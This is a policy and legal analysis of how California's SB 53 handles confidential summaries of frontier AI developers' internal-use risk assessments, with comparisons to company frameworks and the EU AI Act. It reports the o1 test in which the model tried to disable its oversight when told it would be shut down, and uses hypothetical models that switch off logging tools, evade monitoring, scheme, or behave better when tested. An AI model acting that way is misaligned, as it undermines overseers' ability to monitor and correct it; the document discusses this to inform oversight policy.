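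xAI, the developer of Grok, has dropped its clearest promise on the subject. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company stated that it reviews catastrophic risks such as oversight evasion before extensive internal rollout. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, no longer contains that sentence. If removing it was a material modification, SB 53 required xAI to publish a justification within 30 days.

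xAI now promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It may also run smaller evaluations after certain events, for instance if integrating a model into xAI's own systems materially increases the risk. It undertakes to go on developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, which is broad enough to include internal use. But it doesn't commit to making that judgement before its staff start relying on the model, and a yearly assessment could come many months later. The June framework doesn't mention Cal OES or the internal-use summaries.

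When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic said the framework covers AI sabotage and loss of control, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Sabotage and loss of control are especially relevant to internal use because a model can cause either without a malicious customer. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law, it listed the confidential summaries among the bill's main requirements and argued that these requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed.

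Meta's, OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks don't state a schedule for submitting summaries, so an outsider can't use them to work out when a summary is due or whether it is late. The omission doesn't show that these companies fail to file, because SB 53 requires a developer to give its schedule to Cal OES, not to publish it.

### Overlap with the public report

A large developer must summarise in its transparency report the assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model" that it made under its framework. That phrase contains no exception for internal use, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes risk from how a developer develops, stores and uses a model. Read literally, SB 53 therefore requires a large developer that assesses a model's internal use to summarise the assessment for Cal OES in confidence and again for the public when it releases the model.

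The main argument against this literal reading is that legislators deliberately removed such assessments from the public disclosure requirements, as the California State Assembly recorded. On the literal reading, that amendment would have achieved much less, keeping assessments of unreleased models private but only delaying publication of the others. A court would probably give the amendment considerable weight, and could also reason that the specific rule on internal use takes priority over the general rule on transparency reports.

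A company can't always separate the two kinds of assessment. A test of whether a model tries to disable its monitoring software is relevant both to the employees who use the model now and to the customers who will use it later. If the company ran the test under its framework as part of its release decision, it must still include the result in the transparency report, even if it has already sent that result to Cal OES.

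Meta has gone further by promising in its framework that the public report on a released model will include evidence of risks Meta observed in earlier deployments, including internal ones. Meta must comply with its framework, so this promise is binding even if SB 53 itself doesn't require the information.

### What an informative summary would contain

METR's (2025) example safety framework gives "internal use risk reports" their own heading, separate from those on the contents and updating of model reports. This makes sense because Cal OES needs information that matters less in a report on a released model, especially how the company uses the model and what it lets the model do.

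The timing of the assessment is one of these things. For *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. Their answers included before, after and a mixture of the two. A later assessment can still be useful, but it can't prevent harm the model has already done. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks before broad internal use and to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold.

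The survey also asked how strict a company's risk management for internal deployment was, and named four subjects for it:

- situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether someone is testing it;
- scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that its developer doesn't share;
- AI research and development;
- offensive cyber capabilities.

A model that recognises tests may behave better during them than in real use, so a summary that relies only on tests could understate the risk. Meta's plan to include evidence from monitoring would help, because monitoring covers what the model does on real tasks.

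Cal OES would also need a measure of how much the company depends on the model. In its 2025 framework, xAI said it might assess the share of its code that its models generate. Google DeepMind may use its own progress in speeding up machine-learning research to decide whether a model has reached the company's thresholds in that field. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and his co-authors name recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research, as one of the problems California still has to address. The first signs would appear inside the companies, and the share of research work that models do without help is an obvious figure to watch.

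Putting these sources together, an informative summary would cover at least the following:

- which models the company uses, since when, and how many employees and automated agents use them;
- what the models can change or access without a person's approval;
- how much of the company's code and research they produce;
- whether the assessment came before broad use, and who outside the company took part;
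- what the tests and the monitoring found, including attempts to get round controls and the number of tasks monitored;
- which tools the model had during the tests;
- which safeguards apply, and what evidence would change the company's conclusion.

In a minimal summary, a company might write, "We assessed the internal use of our frontier models under our framework and found the risk acceptable." It could instead report that 400 engineers have used a model as a coding agent since February, that the model switched off a logging tool twice in 30,000 monitored tasks, and that staff took four days to notice the second case. Cal OES could do very little with the minimal summary, but it could compare the detailed figures with the next quarter's to see whether the problem was getting worse.

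A fixed template has a drawback, since specific tests become less useful as models improve. But most of the items above are facts about use rather than test scores. The number of employees with access and the model's permissions, for example, will still be informative in five years. A company that keeps reasonable records could report them quickly.

### A model in use from February and on release from July

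The following example is hypothetical. It assumes that a large frontier developer files quarterly on the first day of January, April, July and October.

| Date in 2027 | What happens in the company | What Cal OES learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 400 engineers start using a new frontier model | Nothing about this model | Nothing about this model; the company's general method is in its published framework |
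| 15 March | Safety staff finish an assessment and find that the model has twice switched off a logging tool | Nothing yet, unless the company has to report a critical safety incident | Nothing |
| 1 April | The company files its quarterly summary | That the company made an assessment, with as much detail as it chose to give | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
| 1 July | The company files its next summary | The content of any new assessment since April | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it |
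| 20 July | The company releases the model and publishes its transparency report | The same as the public | Summaries of the assessments of the model, but perhaps not of the one from March |

Cal OES gets its first information 58 days after the engineers start using the model, and the public gets its first report after 168 days. Even then, a reader may not find out about the logging tool, depending on whether the transparency report has to cover the March assessment and, if it does, how much detail the company includes in its summary.

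The incident rules could bring the first date forward slightly. If the model switched off the tool as part of a deception against its developer, and the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, the company would have to report it within 15 days of discovery. If the company discovered the incident on 15 March, the report would be due by 30 March, two days before the quarterly summary. If the model switched off the tool only because it slowed down a task, the company could wait for the summary.

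If the safety staff finished the assessment on 5 April instead of 15 March, the company wouldn't have to summarise it until 1 July, by which time the engineers would have used the model for almost five months. Only the company's framework could require an earlier assessment. A promise to assess before extensive internal use, like the one xAI removed, would probably have required one before 2 February, although the summary could still have waited until April.

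If the company had chosen to file every January, Cal OES would receive the summary more than five months after the model's release. If the company cancelled the release in June, it would never have to publish a report on the model. Cal OES would still have the April summary, and the company would have to summarise any further assessments for as long as its engineers kept using the model.

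## Why were internal-use assessments taken out of public view?

The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. On 5 September, 24 days before Newsom signed the bill, legislators replaced that requirement with a confidential filing to Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this among the changes legislators made to address opposition, but it doesn't say which opponent asked for it or why the redactions allowed in the July version weren't enough.

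### What the California Report recommended

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published on 17 June 2025. It took no position on any bill, and both supporters and opponents of SB 53 later quoted it.

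The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended that policy "should often prioritize public-facing transparency", because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice a technology's harms, especially when governments have few resources to look for them. According to the report, companies would also compete on safety if their risk assessments were public and independently verified, because a company that fell behind would stand out.

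But they wrote that in some cases a government agency or a credible auditor may be the right recipient, depending on what the policy is for. Companies could "at little risk" give the government sensitive commercial information that is hard to publish, provided the government has good information security. On security, they thought developers could publish general details about a model's risks, but should be careful with details of specific vulnerabilities and first warn the people able to fix them. They rejected secrecy as a general way of keeping AI systems secure.

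Two of their historical cases concern companies that kept internal risk research private. Tobacco companies confirmed in private studies that smoking was harmful while paying for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company stressed uncertainty in public. In both cases, officials and the public lacked information that the companies had. With a confidential filing, only officials receive such information.

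Bommasani and colleagues argued that oversight is critical for internal testing and safety controls as well as for model outputs. They compared this with biosecurity, where rules cover laboratory research whether or not anyone releases the product. They cited a test in which OpenAI's o1 model, led to believe it was being monitored and would be shut down, tried to disable the oversight mechanism in 5 per cent of cases. They thought such results probably didn't show an immediate risk, but wanted policymakers to have access to them.

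They didn't specifically recommend publishing internal-use assessments. Their general preference supports the July version of SB 53, but their exceptions allow for the September version.

### The July bill

The bill as amended on 8 July would have required every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its revenue, to publish on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. Each developer would also have had to publish a safety and security protocol, the forerunner of the frontier AI framework, stating how many days it would take to report these assessments. Outsiders could therefore have worked out when a report was late.

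The July bill already let developers redact these reports, under the same rules that now apply to the framework and the transparency report.

In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called publishing internal-use assessments "particularly important" because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and transparency reports cover only deployed models. It expected publication to help decision-makers, experts and the public understand and prepare for those risks.

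For its hearing on 16 July, the committee agreed amendments with Wiener that would have made more information public. The amendments extended the publication duty to assessments of "dangerous capabilities", which included the ability to assist in a cyberattack. A company would have had to publish an assessment of that ability even if the company hadn't linked it to mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Developers would also have had to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached one of their own danger thresholds. This requirement wasn't limited to released models, so the state could have received an early warning about a model that only employees were using.

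The committee also warned that other decision-makers could overlook significant risks if only the Attorney General saw reports of critical safety incidents, as the bill then provided. It therefore added a yearly public report summarizing the incidents without naming companies. In September, legislators gave the internal-use summaries a single recipient too, but they didn't extend the yearly report to cover those summaries.

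### What changed on 5 September

| | Bill as amended on 8 July | Bill as amended on 5 September |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | "clearly and conspicuously publish on its internet website" | "transmit to the Office of Emergency Services" |
| Document | "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" | "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" |
| Developers covered | All above the computing threshold | Only those that also have revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates |
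| Schedule | Set by the developer in its public protocol, in days | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing |
| Sensitive material | Redacted, with a public description and justification | Kept from the public along with the rest of the summary |

In the September wording, legislators replaced public assessments with summaries sent to Cal OES, so neither the public nor the state gets the full assessments. A wish for confidentiality could explain why legislators dropped publication, but it doesn't explain why Cal OES gets only a summary, because a company could send the full assessment to an agency that keeps it secret.

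One argument for summaries is security, because anyone who broke into Cal OES's systems would find less there. A more ordinary explanation may be that legislators shortened the internal-use disclosures as they were shortening others throughout the bill. The July version required the public transparency report to include the results of any risk assessment under the developer's protocol, while the September version required only a summary.

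The September amendments also reduced what the state learns about internal use through incident reports. They removed the duty to report when a model first reaches a danger threshold. The July bill would have required a developer to report any model that deceived it to get round its controls or monitoring, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke the behaviour. The final law requires a report only if the deception also demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. An engineer who catches an internal model hiding its actions may therefore have nothing to report, although the July bill would have covered the case.

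Incident reports now went to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General. In July, the committee had asked whether the Attorney General was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. That concern may be why legislators chose an emergency agency, although the committee gives no reason for the choice in its September analysis. The concern about speed applies more to incident reports than to quarterly summaries, which rarely call for an emergency response.

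The committee reused much of its July text in September but dropped the sentence about helping experts and the public to prepare. It repeated that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, this time to support a filing that the public can't read. In July it wrote that the bill would give "insight and scrutiny" from training to deployment. In September it changed this to "some insight and scrutiny", which seems accurate.

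### Who asked for the change

The committee doesn't say in either of its analyses who asked for confidential filing. Several of the other September changes can be traced to a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, which opposed the bill unless it was amended. According to the committee, the groups objected to letting the Attorney General redefine which developers the law covers, and legislators removed that power. The groups also asked for simpler, more unified definitions, and legislators dropped "dangerous capabilities" as a separate term. The groups wanted developers to be able to rely on model cards with a high-level summary of their evaluations, which is close to what the final law allows for transparency reports.

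The parts of the letter that the committee quotes don't mention publishing internal-use assessments. The groups' main complaint about confidentiality concerned the protocol. They compared publishing detailed cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations and guards' procedures online. They also wanted redactions to cover "other confidential or proprietary information", a wider category than trade secrets.

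Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association that opposed the bill outright, argued that even describing what a company had redacted, and why, could expose business strategies or vulnerabilities. This objection fits internal-use reports better, though it was made about transparency reports. If the argument is right, redaction can't fully solve the problem.

These letters make it likely that industry pressure contributed to the change, but they don't show who proposed it. The committee quotes only parts of some letters, and lobbyists and legislators can also settle such matters in conversation.

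Confidential filing didn't satisfy the trade groups, even if they had asked for it. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still opposed the September bill unless legislators amended it further. The committee reports that they called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries. They wrote that without "ironclad safeguards", the requirements could make people less safe. The objection to quarterly reporting is fairly weak, since a developer can set another reasonable schedule. The concern about theft is more serious, because a single portal with summaries from every large developer would be an attractive target.

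The groups also claimed that the California Report warns against this level of disclosure, but the passage they quoted doesn't support this. There, the report advises care with specific details about concrete vulnerabilities and says developers can publish general details about risk. Elsewhere, it explicitly accepts giving sensitive commercial information to a government that can protect it, which is roughly what the September bill required.

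None of the supporters the committee quotes specifically defended publishing these assessments. The bill's sponsors were Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In July, Secure AI Project and its allies praised the duty to manage internal-use risks as a direct reflection of the California Report, but in the quoted letter they don't discuss who should read the results. The only letter of support quoted in September is Anthropic's, which doesn't mention the earlier duty to publish. Anthropic is also the only frontier developer that either analysis lists as a supporter or opponent.

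The lists may not show what everyone thought of the final wording. The committee cautions that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions, because the amendments had appeared in print only late the week before. A group could still have been listed as a supporter while disliking this change.

### Redacted publication or confidential filing

Opponents argued for secrecy mainly by citing security and commercial confidentiality. The July bill already allowed redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, so these reasons alone don't justify keeping a whole document confidential.

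Under the July bill, the company whose model twice switched off a logging tool could have published the number of cases and how long staff took to notice them, while redacting the tool's name and the model's method. Other developers could then have checked their own models for the same behaviour, and researchers could have studied whether it was becoming more common. Under the final law, the company tells Cal OES about the cases, perhaps in one sentence, and nobody else has a right to know about them.

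Supporters of publication can add that Cal OES may do little with the summaries. SB 53 requires it to review incident reports from developers, but the committee lists no similar duty for the internal-use summaries. Confidential summaries also can't create the public competition over safety that Bommasani and colleagues hoped for, because companies and their customers can't compare them.

The best defense of the change is that the July bill didn't require developers to give any official the unredacted text. A company could have redacted its most alarming finding and kept the original in its own files, where the Attorney General might have seen it only after a dispute. A confidential channel lets a company tell the state things it would never publish, including details of a weakness it hasn't yet fixed. But the final law doesn't secure this advantage, because a developer can comply by submitting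 a summary that contains less than a redacted report would have.

Publication could also have discouraged companies from looking for problems. The July duty covered "any assessment", so a company that examined its internal models often would have had to publish more bad news than one that rarely did. Lawyers might have advised staff to write fewer or blander assessments. The July bill limited this somewhat by requiring a developer to describe its tests for internal use in its protocol and implement that protocol, but the developer wrote the protocol and could have promised fewer tests. Confidential filing weakens the incentive to assess less but doesn't remove it, because a company that makes fewer assessments still has fewer to summarise.

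The objection that redaction notes give secrets away is weaker. The July bill required companies to explain a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permitted. A company that removed a description of a flaw in its monitoring could therefore have written "details removed for cybersecurity reasons," without revealing to attackers that the flaw existed. Competitors might still have learned from regular reports that a company was using a powerful unreleased model, even with the model's name removed. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping that secret for a while, which could justify delaying publication.

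There is a good case for keeping sensitive details confidential, but a much weaker one for withholding every general finding. Legislators could have protected the details and still published the findings. Under SB 1047, according to the committee, the public and the Attorney General would both have received redacted records, and the Attorney General could have requested unredacted copies. The same arrangement for internal use would have let the public read the general findings and the state check what the company had removed. It would also have given the state more sensitive material to protect, and companies would still have had a reason to write cautiously.

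## How secret are the summaries once Cal OES holds them?

California generally lets anyone read the records its agencies hold, but SB 53 exempts the internal-use summaries that developers file with Cal OES. It also restricts who within the state government may see them, and that restriction may well matter more than the exemption.

### The California Public Records Act

The right to read agency records comes from the California Public Records Act, which the Legislature passed in 1968 and modeled on the federal Freedom of Information Act. Chief Justice Guerrero (2026) summarizes its rules in *City of Gilroy v. Superior Court*. Everyone may inspect any public record unless the Legislature has expressly provided otherwise. An agency normally has 10 days to decide whether it must release a requested record, and it must give its reasons. An agency that relies on an exemption must show that the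 exemption covers the record. In 2004 voters added the right of access to the state constitution and told courts to read laws broadly when they further access and narrowly when they limit it.

Some exemptions cover particular kinds of record, such as personnel files and police investigations. A catch-all exemption, described in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (California Court of Appeal, 2012), lets an agency withhold a record if, on the facts of the case, the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

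If SB 53 had no exemption of its own, Cal OES would have to justify withholding each summary that someone requested. If a journalist asked for the one about the model that switched off a logging tool, Cal OES would have to persuade a court that secrecy clearly served the public better than disclosure, or that the summary contained trade secrets. The court might well let it withhold only some passages.

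### What SB 53 exempts

In section 22757.13(f), the California Legislature exempted three kinds of document from the Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, reports of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and reports from employees under SB 53's whistleblower rules. To withhold a document, Cal OES only has to show that it is one of these kinds, without weighing one public interest against another. The exemption covers the whole report, so Cal OES probably doesn't have to release a redacted version either. Even a summary that contains only the developer's conclusion that the risk is acceptable, with no sensitive details, is exempt.

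Courts read exemptions narrowly, though, so other records Cal OES will have about the summaries may not be exempt. For example, a developer that doesn't want to file quarterly must send Cal OES its own schedule in writing, and a letter listing four dates would be hard to call a report of a risk assessment. The same goes for a count of the summaries received, an email reminding a company that it is late, or a memo on which staff may open the files. Cal OES could still try the catch-all exemption for these, but it would have to justify withholding them. The California Attorney General's Office's *Summary public records act* describes the Act's primary purpose as letting the public monitor how its government functions. Records of how Cal OES handles the summaries fit that purpose better than the summaries do.

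The Gilroy case could help someone who wants such records. A legal aid foundation had asked the city for police body-camera footage of homeless encampment clearances. The state Supreme Court held that a requester can sometimes get a ruling on the parties' rights even after the agency has handed over every non-exempt record it still has. At a minimum, the requester can get one if it would resolve a continuing dispute and has some likelihood of affecting future requests. Developers file summaries several times a year, so a dispute about the schedule letters would probably recur.

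In its other holding, which is less helpful to requesters, the court rejected the foundation's argument that the Public Records Act requires an agency to keep records for three years after withholding them as exempt. Gilroy had already destroyed its older footage under a one-year retention policy. SB 53 doesn't set how long Cal OES must keep the summaries, so that depends on other retention rules. If a later Legislature opened the summaries to the public, the earliest ones might no longer exist.

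### The reason the Legislature gave

California's constitution requires the Legislature to support any new limit on public access with findings that show what interest the limit protects and why that interest needs protection. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press compares such findings to those a court must make before sealing a record.

The Legislature justified exempting all three kinds of document in one sentence of SB 53, finding that they "may contain" details whose release could endanger the public or interfere with the response to an incident.

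This is a rather weak reason for keeping the summaries secret. The concern about responding to an incident makes much less sense for a quarterly summary than for a report that a company files while it is still trying to regain control of a model. Public safety is a good reason to hide how a model got around its monitoring, but "may contain" implies that some summaries won't contain anything dangerous. The Legislature didn't explain why Cal OES couldn't release those, or release the others with the dangerous lines blacked out. It also didn't cite trade secrets as a reason, although it lets developers redact them from the documents they publish.

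A requester could argue that the Legislature's one-sentence finding doesn't demonstrate a need for a blanket exemption. That argument would be hard to win, because judges would probably be reluctant to overrule the Legislature about dangerous information. The finding could matter more in a dispute over a borderline record. If Cal OES claimed that a schedule letter was exempt, for example, the requester could argue that releasing a list of filing dates wouldn't threaten public safety.

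### Could Cal OES publish a summary if it wanted to?

The Public Records Act's exemptions usually allow an agency to withhold a record but don't forbid it to release one. The California Court of Appeal explained this in the Marken case, and the state Supreme Court called the exemptions "permissive, not mandatory" in *CBS v. Block* (1986), a phrase that Guerrero quotes. Gilroy, for example, released some footage that it still considered exempt, partly to avoid a dispute.

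The Government Code has a rule to the same effect, but it doesn't quite fit SB 53. *California § 7921.500* (Counsel Stack, 2021) lets an agency open records about its own administration even if they fall under a list of exemptions elsewhere in the code, unless another law prohibits disclosure. SB 53 didn't add its exemption to that list, and a company's risk assessment isn't obviously a record about the administration of Cal OES. Still, subdivision (f) doesn't itself prohibit disclosure. It exempts the summaries from a law that compels disclosure, and it would be odd if that alone made disclosure illegal.

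Section 22757.13(b)(2) requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" so that "only personnel with a specific need to know the information" can access reports related to internal use. Cal OES must also protect the reports from unauthorised access. Posting a summary online would conflict with the need-to-know limit because anyone could read it.

Cal OES almost certainly can't publish a summary on its own initiative because of the need-to-know rule. The word "only" in that rule leaves very little room to include the general public, and the Legislature also required a way to submit the summaries "confidentially". The provision could instead be about hackers and curious colleagues, in which case a release that the head of Cal OES approves wouldn't be "unauthorised". The constitutional rule of narrow reading supports this interpretation a little.

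If Cal OES decided to publish a summary anyway, the developer could go to court before the release. The California Court of Appeal (2018) describes reverse-CPRA actions, in which an interested party sues to stop an agency from releasing an exempt record. In the Marken case, a teacher sued to stop his school district from giving a parent an investigation report about him, and the court refused to block the release. A developer would need more than the exemption, which lets the agency choose whether to release the record. The need-to-know rule would give the developer a much stronger argument than the teacher had.

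The developer could also claim trade secret privilege. BBK's *New Public Records Act Opinion Considers Extent of Trade Secret Privilege*, a law firm's note on a case about the drug maker Amgen, reports that disclosure to third parties may compromise the privilege even when a statute requires the disclosure. Amgen had sent a notice of price increases to about 170 purchasers, and the statute didn't require them to keep it confidential. An AI developer sends its summary to one agency with a duty to protect it, so its claim should be stronger than Amgen's.

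According to Public.Law's *Government Code section 7921.505*, an agency that discloses an exempt record to one member of the public gives up the exemption, so it can't release the record to one journalist and refuse the rest. In *Ardon v. City of LA*, the California Supreme Court limited this rule to intentional disclosures. The exemption would still apply if a Cal OES clerk attached a summary to the wrong email. It would probably still apply after a leak by a rogue employee too, because the rule covers only what employees do within the scope of their jobs.

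### Incident reports and internal-use summaries compared

Cal OES receives both kinds of document through the same portal, and neither is available under the Public Records Act, but the agency's duties for each are quite different.

| | Critical safety incident reports | Internal-use summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Who files | All frontier developers; members of the public may | Large frontier developers |
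| Contents that SB 53 specifies | The date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | None beyond a summary of any assessment |
| Access within the state | No separate need-to-know rule | Only personnel with a specific need to know |
| Review by Cal OES | Mandatory for developers' reports, optional for the public's | No express duty |
| Passing on to others | Cal OES or the Attorney General may send them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies | No express power |
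| Checks before passing on | Strong consideration of risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security | None stated |
| Public Records Act | Exempt | Exempt |
| Annual report | Anonymised and aggregated, from 1 January 2027, for the Legislature and the Governor | None |

Reports from employees are treated nearly the same way as incident reports. The state may share them with the same bodies, and the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual report about them from 2027. The internal-use summaries are therefore the only exempt documents that the law neither expressly allows the state to share nor requires it to report on annually.

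The Legislature can still learn something about internal use, because Cal OES asks on the incident form whether an event involved it. Cal OES could report, for example, that two of the year's five incidents involved internal use. But this would cover only events that met the high threshold for a critical safety incident, so it probably wouldn't include a case where a model switched off a logging tool to save time.

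The Legislature probably meant the need-to-know rule to cover only summaries, since it put the rule in the subdivision on summaries and expressly allowed Cal OES to pass on incident reports. But the rule applies to "any reports related to internal use", which literally includes an incident report about an unreleased model.

### Does the missing power to share amount to a ban?

The drafting suggests that the Legislature deliberately left the summaries out of subdivision (e), on sharing. That subdivision names incident reports and employee reports, while subdivision (f), on exemption from the Public Records Act, names those two and the internal-use assessments. Courts often infer from such a contrast that an omission was intentional, and the need-to-know rule also supports that reading.

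*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes Cal OES's discretion to share reports with the Governor, state departments and the Legislature. It then adds that reports of internal-use assessments are "still shielded from public disclosure". That rules out releasing the summaries to the public but leaves unclear whether Cal OES may show them to another agency.

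A complete ban on sharing the summaries would make enforcement difficult. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to transmit a compliant summary or makes a misleading statement in one, and it is hard to see how the Attorney General's lawyers could judge either violation without reading the summary. The need-to-know rule refers to "personnel", not specifically Cal OES's personnel, so it can reasonably include a lawyer in another department who is investigating a possible violation. If Cal OES shared the summary with an agency that agreed to keep it confidential, section 7921.505 would preserve the exemption, but that section doesn't itself authorise the sharing.

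The case for sharing the summaries gets weaker the less a recipient has to do with enforcement. The Governor or a close aide would plausibly need to know about a model that might cause an emergency, but perhaps not about every routine filing. Legislators who want to understand the industry have a general interest in the summaries rather than a specific need for them. Sharing with a federal agency is the hardest to justify, since SB 53 expressly lets the state send it incident reports and employee reports but has no such provision for the summaries. The agency's copy would also presumably fall under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has exemptions but no catch-all exemption like California's.

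Cal OES can still share some information in serious cases. If a summary describes what looks like a critical safety incident, Cal OES can ask the developer why it hasn't filed an incident report, and may pass that report on once it is filed. It could also give other officials a general warning without showing them the summary, because the rule limits access to "reports". How much detail the warning could include is uncertain, and a cautious lawyer at Cal OES would probably advise against including much.

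SB 53 does not expressly forbid Cal OES to publish anonymised statistics about the summaries. A statement like "two developers reported that a model had interfered with its monitoring" would be useful to researchers without revealing any method. But there are so few large frontier developers that readers might guess which two it meant. The Legislature addressed this risk for incident reports by barring trade secrets and other sensitive information from the annual report, but Cal OES would have to set its own limits for the summaries.

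### Must anyone read them?

SB 53 doesn't expressly require anyone at Cal OES to read the summaries. If Cal OES doesn't assign anyone to analyse them, then strictly speaking nobody there has a specific need to know what is in them under the need-to-know rule.

A lawyer could argue that the law implies a duty to review the summaries. The Legislature wrote that mandatory reporting should give the government "timely and accurate information", which a report can't do if nobody reads it, and it asked for SB 53 to be construed liberally. But subdivision (d) requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, so the Legislature evidently knew how to impose such a duty when it wanted one.

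An outsider can't tell from SB 53 whether Cal OES reads every summary closely. It may, since it can assign staff to the work without new legislation, and it would be strange to build a secure portal and then ignore the submissions. The best evidence would be Cal OES's own records on staffing and procedure, which the exemption for the summaries doesn't clearly cover.

### What a lawsuit could bring out

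The exemption applies to requests under the Public Records Act and doesn't give a developer a privilege to withhold evidence in court. If the Attorney General sued a large developer over a misleading summary, state lawyers could use discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial) to ask for the full assessment behind it, the monitoring logs, and the emails in which staff discussed what to leave out.

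The Attorney General must suspect a violation first, however. A developer that accurately reports an alarming result has complied with this part of SB 53, and the Attorney General can't sue just to find out more. When a summary is misleading, the Attorney General may not find out unless Cal OES shares it or an employee comes forward. The underlying records may also be gone, since SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted text only for documents they publish.

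The public would learn less than the Attorney General. Records an agency produces in discovery go only to the parties in the case, and section 7921.505 preserves the exemption for them. Outsiders would see only what the parties filed in open court, and the developer would surely ask the judge to seal the sensitive parts. If the parties settled early, the public might see little.

Private lawsuits are another possible way to obtain a company's internal assessments. Only the Attorney General can recover SB 53's penalties, but the law preserves rights and remedies under other laws. Someone injured by a company's model could therefore sue for damages and seek the assessments as evidence. This would happen only after harm had occurred, so it would do little to provide the early warning the system is meant to give.

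### What legislators could find out

Legislators can call Cal OES officials to a hearing and ask how many summaries have arrived, whether any were late, who reads them and what Cal OES has done as a result. Officials can answer these questions without revealing what any company wrote, and their answers might be more useful for overseeing Cal OES than the summaries themselves.

The contents of the summaries are harder to get. Cal OES could refuse to hand them over, citing the need-to-know rule and its lack of power to share them. A committee with subpoena power could challenge that refusal, but it is unclear who would win. The committee might have more success asking the developers, because the need-to-know rule binds only Cal OES. A company could answer voluntarily, refuse, or offer a private briefing. Much would depend on how badly legislators wanted the information, and they could also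 amend SB 53.

### What employees may disclose

An employee can reveal what a summary leaves out. SB 53 protects safety staff ("covered employees") who do so, but only if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

For the summaries, the first ground is probably more useful. Suppose a safety researcher knows that her company's model got around its monitoring 40 times in a quarter, and the summary mentions "isolated anomalies". She can report that as a misleading statement without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. If the company accurately reports all 40 cases, it hasn't misled anyone, and she would have to show a specific and substantial danger.

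Whistleblower reports can also cover some models that the summaries don't. The whistleblower chapter's definition of catastrophic risk covers foundation models generally, not just those above 10^26 operations. An employee of a frontier developer could therefore report a danger from a half-trained checkpoint, even though the company wouldn't yet have to summarise an assessment of its use.

Information that an employee reports still isn't released to the public. SB 53's list of protected recipients doesn't include journalists or Cal OES, and the employee's report is exempt from the Public Records Act. The Attorney General may share the report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, so the law expressly allows an employee's account of an internal model to be shared more widely within government than the company's own summary.

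Some of the protections are fairly strong. If an employee proves that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. But many people who work with an internal model have no formal responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who only uses the model to write code might notice that it had disabled a logging tool and still not be a covered employee. Such staff can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report violations. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

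### What the developer may publish itself

SB 53 doesn't stop a developer from publishing its own summary. The need-to-know rule restricts Cal OES, and the exemption concerns requests to public agencies. A company could post each summary online the day it files it, with a few lines removed for security. It could also publish the full assessment, which Cal OES may never receive.

Voluntary publication of a company's summary is the simplest way for the public to learn about internal use before a model's release. The company controls what it publishes, so it can release only the summaries from good quarters unless its framework commits it to more. A developer must describe and justify its redactions in documents it publishes to comply with section 22757.12. A voluntary copy of a confidential summary probably isn't one of those documents, so the company could omit a paragraph without disclosing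 the omission. The ban on materially misleading statements would still apply.

Readers also couldn't check that the published version matched the one on file. Cal OES's copy stays exempt even after the developer publishes its own, because only a disclosure by the agency waives the exemption. Cal OES could compare the two versions if someone there were assigned to read them.

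## How does the EU divide the same information?

The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and document the results. Most of that documentation goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Act itself requires developers to publish only one detailed document about a model, a summary of the content used to train it.

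The duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning companies that develop them and place them on the EU market. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Unlike SB 53, the Act sets no minimum revenue. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

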